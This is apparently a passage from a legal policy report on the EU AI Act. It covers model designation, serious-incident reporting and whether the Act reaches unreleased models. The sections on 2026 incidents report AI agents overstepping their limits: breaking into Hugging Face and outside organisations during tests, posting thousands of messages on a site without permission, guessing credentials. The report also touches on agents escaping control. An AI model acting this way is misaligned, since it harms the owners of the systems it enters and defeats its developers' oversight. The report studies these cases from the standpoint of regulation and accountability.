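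The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a model must meet that definition before the seven criteria matter. ESM3 clearly meets one part of the definition, because it can be built into other software. It is much less clear that ESM3 has "significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

Qureshi and colleagues find some support in Recital 98 of the Act for treating ESM3 models as general. Under the recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), should count as general. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 models can generate new protein sequences, predict their structure, find a sequence that produces a given shape and identify what a protein does. These tasks are distinct, although they all concern proteins.

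The Commission's guidelines suggest that the protein model ESM3 is not general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's reason is that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models that don't qualify include ones trained for chess, weather or physical systems. The Commission says this criterion isn't an absolute rule, but it would have to depart from its own reasoning to include ESM3.

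The downloadable version probably fails the compute part as well. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest model was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through that data would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the smallest model would need about 165 passes to reach the stated figure. The largest model, with 98 billion parameters, would need fewer than three, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that one. The smallest model would then be below 10^23 FLOP unless it went through the data more than 15 times.

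A test based on abilities would probably exclude ESM3 too. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposed four areas in which a general-purpose model should be competent:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

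They don't require human language, and testers would adapt the tests to the model's format. ESM3 might do well at finding patterns and generalising from examples, but it's hard to see how a model that outputs proteins could demonstrate logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues note that some kinds of output are too limited to show competence in any area.

Suppose that the Commission nevertheless accepted ESM3 as general-purpose. It would then have to go through Annex XIII.

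| Criterion | ESM3 | Case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion, depending on the version | Weak |
| (b) Training data | 771 billion tokens, mostly of use for biology | Weak on size, better on quality |
| (c) Training compute | About 10^24 FLOP for the largest version | Weak: a tenth of the threshold |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Protein sequence, structure and function | Strong: the Annex names biological sequences |
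| (e) Capabilities | Advanced protein design and several related tasks with little retraining | Mixed: little sign of autonomy or tool use |
| (f) Business users in the EU | No figure | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | No figure | Unknown |

The result depends on what the Commission compares ESM3 with. Criterion (d) refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, which suggests judging a protein model against other protein models. On that comparison, Qureshi and colleagues have a good case. But Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalence to the most advanced general-purpose models, and it isn't obvious how skill at designing proteins could equal skill at nearly everything else. The Commission could argue instead that the model's possible impact on public health is equivalent, but the Annex describes impact only by how many people use a model.

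Even a successful designation might do little about the small version of ESM3, which worries people most. Anyone can download it, and a designation wouldn't recall existing copies. The two larger models are available only through the company's own interface, which has safety filters. ESM3 also dates from 2024, so if it counts as already on the EU market before August 2025, its provider may have until August 2027 to comply. The provider might also argue that the small version is exempt, because the Act doesn't cover models developed and used solely for scientific research.

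Qureshi and colleagues call designation the easiest short-term remedy, but they also recommend that the Commission revise its guidelines, for instance by dropping the language requirement. More ambitiously, they propose amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take years, but it is the better solution. Interpreting "general-purpose" broadly enough to cover a protein model would bring in other specialised models that pose no particular danger, while an amendment could target the dangerous ones directly.

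### Reassessment and the missing list

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation six months after the decision. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

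Six months is a long time for a small company to carry out risk assessments it thinks are unnecessary, but it isn't long enough to make designation very risky for the Commission. If officials have good but incomplete evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, designating it by mistake would mean some months of extra work for one provider, whereas waiting could do much more harm.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026, although Chapter V, which gives it that power, had applied for 16 months. The AI Office had started using other powers by then, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

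Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list should include both designated models and those classified through the compute threshold. The article sets no deadline for the first version, and the Commission does not appear to have published one.

The list would be useful for early warning. Outside researchers who tested a new model and found it as capable as the best models could check the list and, if the model was missing, tell the AI Office. Without a list, they can't easily know whether the Office has overlooked a model or has been supervising it for months.

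### How early a designation can come

Early designation is difficult mainly because of a lack of evidence. The type of data a model handles is known from the start, so biological models would be the easiest to designate early if the Act didn't require a model to be general-purpose. For a language model, the case for designation usually depends on its capabilities, which the provider can test before the Commission does. According to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only once it is on the market.

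Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matches the best in the world at finding software flaws. The company doesn't notify the Commission, whose guidance allows this, and publishes the model and its test scores in March. The AI Office first sees the scores when the public does. EU law gives the company the right to be heard before the Commission designates its model, so the designation might not come until May.

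If the provider runs the model on its own computers, a designation in May could still be early enough. The provider would have to assess the risks, and could add safeguards before criminals had done much with the model. If the provider released the model for download, criminals would have had their own copies since March, and the designation would mainly affect the next version. In both cases, the Commission would be acting on information that was already public.

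The Commission could get the information sooner without a new law, because the 10^25 FLOP cut-off for notifications is its own interpretation of Article 52(1). It could instead tell providers which test results would count as matching the best models, and expect them to notify it within two weeks of a model achieving those results.

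## When must a provider report a serious incident, and what was reported in 2026?

The AI Office can't watch every model in use, so it relies on providers to tell it when something goes wrong. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to track and document serious incidents (quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a lawyers' guide from act legal). The provider must also report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

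Most of the incidents that drew attention in 2026 happened before August. Providers already had a duty to report serious incidents then, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident. Under the text in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

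- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition suits ordinary products better than the most advanced models. It probably covers a case where a chatbot's bad advice puts one user in hospital, although that isn't a danger to the whole EU. But if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) break into three companies' computers and leave without doing lasting damage, the definition may not apply.

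The definition also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to providers of models. Other companies build products on a model, and its provider may be the last to learn that one of those products has hurt someone. The lawmakers explain in *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* (ai-act-law.eu) that a provider should report when the "development or use" of its model causes a serious incident. The word "development" matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model at that stage.

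### How serious, and harm to whom?

The draft guidance is the most detailed official reading of the definition of a serious incident. The Commission published it in September 2025 for the separate reporting duty that Article 73 places on providers of high-risk AI systems. It expressly excludes Article 55, but both duties use the same definition, so a provider of a systemic-risk model has good reason to consider it.

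In the Commission's view, harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital or impairs a bodily function, even temporarily. Disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include the destruction of specialised equipment that is hard to replace and the permanent loss of essential records. A cyberattack that blacked out a city for a day wouldn't count as irreversible disruption if power was restored, but it would be reportable if someone in a hospital died because of the outage.

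Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The Commission suggests that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. It would also consider whether the damage is permanent, affects people's livelihoods or spreads to related operations. These tests work better for a car than for a website, because much of the software programmers rely on is free and has no purchase price, and it's hard to say how long a site has to be down before it is unusable.

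Article 3(49) doesn't use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights, so a literal reading could make a single unlawful disclosure of someone's personal data reportable. The Commission would count only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. It wants to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action.

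The definition of a serious incident doesn't specify where the harm has to happen. A provider of a high-risk system reports to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, which suggests harm inside the EU, but Article 55 has no such wording. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a public inbox. An incident in Australia is as useful for early warning as one in the EU if the same model is sold in both places. But a provider could argue that a law governing the EU market doesn't oblige it to report harm elsewhere.

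Deciding what counts as a cause is also difficult. Under the draft guidance, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. Harm can also build up as many systems interact, even if none does much damage alone. The criticism looks stronger after 2026, when some incidents involved hundreds or thousands of agents.

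The most important gap concerns cyberattacks. A break-in is not itself one of the four harms, so a provider has to judge whether it seriously damaged property or led to something worse. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in guidance that doesn't bind providers.

### Near misses

The Act doesn't mention near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. A provider that stops its model from causing a disaster has no clear duty under Article 55(1)(c) to report the near miss.

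The Code of Practice goes a little further and mentions near misses in three of its measures, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a consultant's analysis (Hennis, 2026). A signatory must draw on near misses when it identifies systemic risks. If they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must reassess its whole safety framework and may have to update its Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. According to the act legal guide, a signatory's incident reports must also include data on near misses that are plausibly connected to a serious incident.

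The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss in only two ways. The company can include it in a new version of the Model Report, if it decides that the near miss changes its assessment of the risk, or report it alongside a serious incident, after the harm has occurred.

### The Code's deadlines

"Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The Code sets deadlines for its signatories, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

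| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

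For incidents involving infrastructure or deaths, act legal adds that a company must report if it reasonably suspects the model was a cause. After the initial report, the company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Suppose a company's AI agents attack a hospital's computers on 1 March and the company finds out on 20 March. Its initial report is due by 25 March and its first update by 22 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June, almost four months after the attack. The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the company's response, but the root cause analysis can come later.

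The initial report must also include any recommendations the company has for the AI Office and national authorities. This is the item closest to a warning, because a company that has just learned how its model got into one hospital's systems may be the only one that knows which other hospitals are at risk.

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It follows the Code's list of required information, and companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). act legal points out that the template has no field for marking a report as initial, interim or final, which could cause confusion when several incidents overlap.

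Signatories also have to look for incidents themselves, because they can only report those they know about. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists news reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources signatories must monitor. They must also give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them.

These deadlines apply only to companies that have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba haven't, and news outlets have reported cases of agents exceeding their limits at all three. These companies still have to report serious incidents without undue delay if their models have systemic risk, but the Commission would have to argue in each case what counts as undue delay. It would also find it harder to argue that a cyberattack is a serious incident, since the Act itself doesn't list cyberattacks.

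### Can reports of harm give early warning?

In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission describes incident reporting as "an early warning system", meant to let authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks early.

Incident reports can serve as early warning when an incident is likely to repeat. If criminals use a model to damage one power station, a report within two days could help protect the others. Reports can also serve as early warning when small harms come before large ones. Ten reports of people hospitalised after following a chatbot's medical advice would help the Office anticipate what an eleventh user might do.

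Incident reporting works much less well for the risks that led lawmakers to regulate these models separately. The first serious incident involving a model and a pathogen could be an epidemic. An AI that has escaped human control might cause no reportable harm until it is too late to stop it. A report two days after the harm would be early for an ordinary investigation, but too late to serve as a warning of these dangers.

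Under the Commission's draft guidance, the word "serious" is meant to exclude most small events. This makes sense for an office with few staff, but patterns show up when many people report many small events, so the exclusion also removes most of the data that could reveal a pattern before a disaster.

### Five cases from 2026

The duty got its first real test from a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits on other people's computers.

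In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported that the site accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and that its operators deleted over 500 malicious files. Also in May, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The site's owner told Euractiv that the incident felt like an old-fashioned attack by internet trolls (*Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*).

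The most serious case came in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

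| Incident | When the provider knew | When the AI Office knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems, May | Unclear | By 18 September, without a formal report | 11 September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI and DseWiki, May | Weeks before 4 September | By 7 September; accounts of a formal report conflict | 4 September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | July | Before the public; OpenAI also filed a formal report | Late July, from OpenAI |
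| Anthropic and three organisations, by July | By 30 July | Before the public; unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini and three companies, 2026 | Nearly two months before the public | Unclear | By 30 November, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google |

The AI Office did best in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before they told the public. The Commission didn't yet have its enforcement powers, so this early notice came from its regular contact with the companies. Officials still expected more information and were considering a more formal follow-up.

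The Office seems to have learned little about the two May cases before the public did. They were the better warnings, because they showed OpenAI agents acting on outside websites in ways the company hadn't allowed, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the Office had heard about them in May, it could have asked OpenAI how it was containing its agents and asked other companies whether they had seen anything similar. But OpenAI would have had to notice the incidents at the time, and it isn't clear that it did.

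### Did OpenAI report the German website?

On 7 September, three days after Reuters broke the DseWiki story, journalists asked the Commission about it. Thomas Regnier, its digital spokesman, replied that the Commission had "indeed received an incident report", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and several other outlets took this to mean a report about DseWiki.

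Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the one involving the German website. It also quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on RubyGems either. Euractiv's version is somewhat more likely, because Euractiv had been tracking the individual reports and the other outlets' quotes don't identify which incident the report was about.

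It also refused to say when it had received the report, the most important fact under a duty to report "without undue delay". Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about DseWiki for weeks and said nothing while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026).

OpenAI may well have complied with the law even if it didn't report DseWiki. Hennis found that none of the four harms clearly applied. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, no known account suggested a breach of fundamental rights, and thousands of unwanted messages on a little-used website fall well short of serious harm to property.

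The RubyGems case is less clear. A four-day freeze on new accounts probably isn't serious harm to property under the Commission's tests, since the registry remained usable. But OpenAI has signed the Code, which would have required it to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning of it. The outside researchers concluded that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it couldn't confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information. OpenAI's duty to report therefore depends on whether the agents tried to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI was better placed than anyone else to investigate that.

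Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face break-in by hundreds of agents met the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it clearly did, while Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did but that future incidents may not. A company's legal department can therefore find reasons not to report almost anything smaller. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may have read the duty fairly narrowly, since OpenAI reported only the worst case.

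### The Commission's warning and OpenAI's answer

Asked about DseWiki, Regnier warned the whole industry that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about what they intend to do. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

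The warning was mainly about the quality of reports. It didn't specify which incidents companies had to report, which was where the law was least clear. A company that wanted to comply would have learned more from a one-page notice that an unauthorised break-in by an AI agent is a serious incident, whatever the damage.

The Commission followed up on the cases it knew about. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation also covered Anthropic. By late November, the Commission was questioning both companies, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

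OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. In a statement on 5 September, quoted by Hennis, it said its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". Misalignment is the industry's term for a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training, testing and use. By contrast, it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a traditional security incident, for which companies have long had procedures.

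That explanation is plausible. A security team knows what to do when someone breaks into a computer. It is less obvious who should deal with an agent that posts thousands of messages on a stranger's website, or whom they should tell. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI kept quiet for weeks after its officials knew about DseWiki.

Euractiv reported that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The framework could improve early warning more than the Act has so far, because it covers misbehaviour even when no one is hurt. But OpenAI can change it without asking the Commission, and it doesn't bind Google or Anthropic.

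### How other industries report incidents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. The paper is aimed at American lawmakers, but the EU faces the same choices it describes.

A reporting system can help people learn from accidents or help a regulator hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two purposes call for different designs. People admit mistakes more readily if they won't be punished, but a regulator needs names, evidence and penalties to hold a company responsible. Wei and Heim suggest that lawmakers who want both may need separate systems.

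Under the AI Act, a provider reports to the same body that can later fine it. The Code tries to make reporting easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the Commission can still investigate what it learns. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident and then faced an investigation into it. Another company might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about doubtful cases, although OpenAI's silence about RubyGems brought it bad publicity.

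Wei and Heim divide the run-up to an accident into stages. If a model tends to ignore limits on what it may do, they would call that flaw a hazard. If the company then connects the model to the internet, it creates a situation in which something can go wrong. If the model gets into a power company's network but changes nothing, that is a near miss, and if it cuts off the power, that is a harm event. Article 55(1)(c) requires a report only at the end of this sequence. Reports of near misses would give better early warning. Near misses have already happened in the real world, so they are more convincing than a worrying test result, but they still leave time to prevent the harm.

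The strongest objection to collecting reports of near misses is that there are so many. Agents ignore instructions every day, and the AI Office couldn't read a report on each case. A threshold and lighter reporting would help. A company could report a near miss involving an outside organisation within days, in half a page, and send monthly totals of less serious cases.

Who sends the reports also matters. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated the American aviation authority received reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic service supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. The authority also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, from pilots to airport workers.

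Under Article 55(1)(c), only the provider has to report. Yet in three of the five cases from 2026, the public first heard from outside researchers, Reuters or *The Wall Street Journal*. Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems, noticed a problem in May, when it had to remove hundreds of files. The outside laboratory that was testing Gemini may also have known a good deal. The article didn't require either of them to tell the AI Office. A victim often can't tell which company's model attacked it, but if it reported the attack, the Office could compare that report with what the providers say.

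Confidentiality affects what people are willing to report. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems that make the reporter's name public from those that keep it confidential or never ask for it. A company can't easily report anonymously on its own model, because the details would identify the company, but it might be more open if the Office promised not to publish its name.

Too much secrecy would make the reports less useful, though. Anthropic and Google were also testing agents in 2026, and a short description of what had happened to OpenAI's agents might have led them to check their own tests. The description could have left out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Wei and Heim treat the decision to share such information as separate from the decision whether to punish anyone, and the Office could share it without naming its source.

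### What should companies have to report?

Fischer and Presta see a gap in both Europe and the United States that leaves companies to decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out of its limits. No US federal law clearly requires them to report such a breakout. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours. But their definitions are much the same as California's, and no known breakout has clearly met them, so the shorter deadline may not apply to breakouts.

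The Californian law has a rule worth copying. A developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours of discovering it, even if no one has been hurt yet. Article 3(49) of the AI Act has no equivalent, so European officials might not hear about a model that poses such a risk until after it has caused a death.

Even that rule wouldn't have covered most of the 2026 cases, in which nobody's life was in danger. A better rule for agents would require a provider to report whenever its model entered or changed someone else's computer system without permission. Based on the public accounts, that would have covered DseWiki, Hugging Face, the Anthropic incidents and the Gemini incidents, and probably RubyGems too. It would also be easier to apply, because the provider wouldn't need to decide how serious the damage was before reporting it.

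Changing Article 3(49) would take new legislation. The Commission and the signatories could add the rule to the Code sooner, but it would then apply only to signatories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not to Meta or the Chinese developers that have not signed.

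## Do the powers reach a model that has not been released?

In several of the 2026 incidents, companies were testing AI agents when the agents broke into other people's computers. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Office's powers cover such tests, because the AI Act mainly regulates products on the EU market. If the powers begin only when a company releases a model, the Office will learn late about any danger that appears before release.

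Companies often use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He also cites METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which found in early 2026 that the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Some of these models help to build their successors. To do that well, a model may need access to the company's code, its computing power and even the software that monitors the model. A model with that much access could do serious damage without being released.

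Suppose a company trains a model for three months and then keeps it in-house for six, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If the company's duties start with training, the AI Office could learn of a dangerous ability months before customers get the model. If the duties start only at release, the Office may know little before then except that a large model is coming.

### Why the Act might not apply before release

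Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, it also applies to providers that put a system "into service", which can mean using it in their own EU offices. Pistillo accepts that, at first sight, this difference excludes a model used only within a company from the Act.

Two exclusions support that view. Article 3(63)'s definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Under Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes work aimed at a product, so the exclusion applies even if a company plans to sell the result.

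On this "market reading", the provider's duties begin only when the model is released. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises a Euronews report in which lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives this argument some support, since it lists research, development and prototyping before release among the Act's exemptions.

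Lawmakers created the exclusion to protect scientific freedom, which is a sensible aim, and most experiments never become products. But the exclusion is harder to justify once an experiment leaves the laboratory, as it does when an agent escapes its test and gets into a stranger's computer, even if the developer did not intend this.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the model found information online and guessed passwords or other credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. A test with live internet access arguably takes place in the real world, but "testing in real-world conditions" more naturally describes a planned trial than an agent's escape from a simulation.

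### Why it might apply from the start of training

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It relies on Recital 114, under which providers should take appropriate measures throughout a model's entire lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the same company later does to develop the model, before or after release.

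The obvious objection to this "lifecycle reading" is that the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Before release, a company has only developed the model.

The duty to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold is the best answer to that objection, because it can arise before training ends. Article 52(1) therefore treats a company as a provider while it is still training the model. If a model counted as general-purpose only once it was released, this early deadline for notification would be almost useless.

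The notification duty shows that the Act applies during training for at least one purpose, but not that every other duty applies then too. Lawmakers might have wanted early notice of a large model without regulating how the company trains it. Sending a notification takes a company very little effort, whereas it could have to stop training because of a risk assessment.

The Commission's guidelines also leave some doubt about when a provider's extra duties start. They define a model's lifecycle as beginning with pre-training, but elsewhere they tie the start of the duties to the point when the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. A model that will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train crosses the compute threshold only a third of the way through, so its provider's duties could start on the first day of training or several weeks later.

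Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, agrees with the Commission that the powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, evaluate them, require safeguards and "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". Nobody disputes that the Act covers models already on the market, but in that statement he doesn't explain what the Office could do about one that isn't. He is more worried that the Office lacks political backing, money and expertise.

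Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation, which is built around events such as placing a product on the market. A model that escapes doesn't fit that scheme well, since nobody has supplied it to anyone. Gori compares this with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

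The lifecycle reading is better for a model that a company plans to sell in the EU. A provider can't sensibly wait until launch day to find out whether its model helps people make weapons. Under the market reading, the provider may still run those tests early so that it complies on the day of release, but the AI Office couldn't insist on seeing the results while there was still time to delay the launch.

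### Models that never leave the company

Some models may never be released. Under Recital 97, a provider's duties don't apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The recital adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its published answers, the European Commission reads the two sentences together to mean that the exception doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

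A company could still argue that its in-house model isn't a general-purpose model, because the recital excludes models used before their release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that isn't general-purpose can't be a systemic-risk model either, so the Commission couldn't rely on the word "always". The argument is weaker if the company's lawyers and recruiters also use the model, since research is then not its sole purpose. But Article 3(63) doesn't contain the word "sole", and a recital can't override an article, so the company might claim the exclusion even then.

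Pistillo thinks there is a more persuasive way to bring in-house models under the Act. Companies usually connect a model to tools and an interface, which turns it into an AI system. If staff in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service, because the Act's definition includes a provider's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

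The European Commission supports the first step of this argument, since it considers an AI agent to typically be an AI system with a general-purpose model inside. However, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) examined definitions from academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and found that they often don't clearly distinguish models from systems. It proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface.

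On that definition, almost any use of a model, including a safety test, involves a system. Pistillo's argument still doesn't cover every experiment, because a company puts a system into service only when it supplies the system for its intended purpose. An engineer in Dublin who uses an unreleased model to write code every day is probably using it for that purpose, but a tester trying to make it misbehave probably isn't.

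The argument also fails if all the staff who use the model are in California. The Act covers AI systems abroad when someone uses their output in the EU, for example when the Californian staff send research results to Dublin. But that rule applies to systems, and Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market only when the system is made available or put into service.

A company might also claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. To work out what "scientific" means, Pistillo looks at the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a chemical a year, and distinguishes it from research aimed at products. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that makes the company's next product cheaper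 to train would not.

The analogy works better for purpose than for size, since a scientific experiment can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider is. Purpose isn't always clear, because a new training method may start as pure research and end up in a product. Even so, a company that spends a very large sum on a general-purpose model will find it hard to claim that its only purpose was science.

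### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident but may not require a report of the next one. For the first half of that conclusion to hold, four things have to be true:

1. The Act covered at least one of the models when the incident happened.
2. The exclusion for testing before release did not apply.
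3. The event was an incident or malfunction of an AI system.
4. It led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms that make an incident serious.

The third is the easiest to establish. The Commission would probably consider the agents AI systems, and an incident doesn't have to be a malfunction. If OpenAI had asked its models to attack a simulated target and they had attacked a real one, that would still be an incident.

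The first two conditions depend on which models took part. If one of them was already on the EU market, the Act covered it, and the exclusion for activity "prior to" its release there no longer applied. If none was, OpenAI had to report only if the lifecycle reading is correct. Recital 115 supports the Commission's position here, because it refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

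The fourth condition is the most doubtful, whichever model was involved. The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but a break-in isn't itself one of the four harms. Establishing a duty to report would require evidence that the agents seriously damaged property or exposed personal data on a large scale.

OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. This doesn't settle whether the Office's powers reach unreleased models, since a cautious company might disclose an incident just to avoid an argument with the regulator.

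The second half of the conclusion is better supported. Suppose that next year an unreleased model enters a hospital's network, explores it and leaves. The incident might fail three of the four conditions because the model isn't on the market, it was still being tested, and nobody can show serious harm. Yet a report of this incident would be more useful for early warning than one about an old model that did expensive damage, because it would reveal what the next generation can do.

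### Three cases

The two readings lead to different results depending on where the model is and what the company plans to do with it.

| Model | Lifecycle reading | Market reading |
|---|---|---|
| On the EU market, misbehaves in a test | All duties and powers apply | The same, unless the tested version counts as a separate model |
| Unreleased successor, meant for the EU | All duties apply; the Office can demand documents and test the model | Notification only, until release |
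| Used only inside the company | Duties apply if the model has systemic risk and a sufficient link to the EU | None |
| Sold only outside the EU | None, unless someone builds it into a product for the EU | The same |

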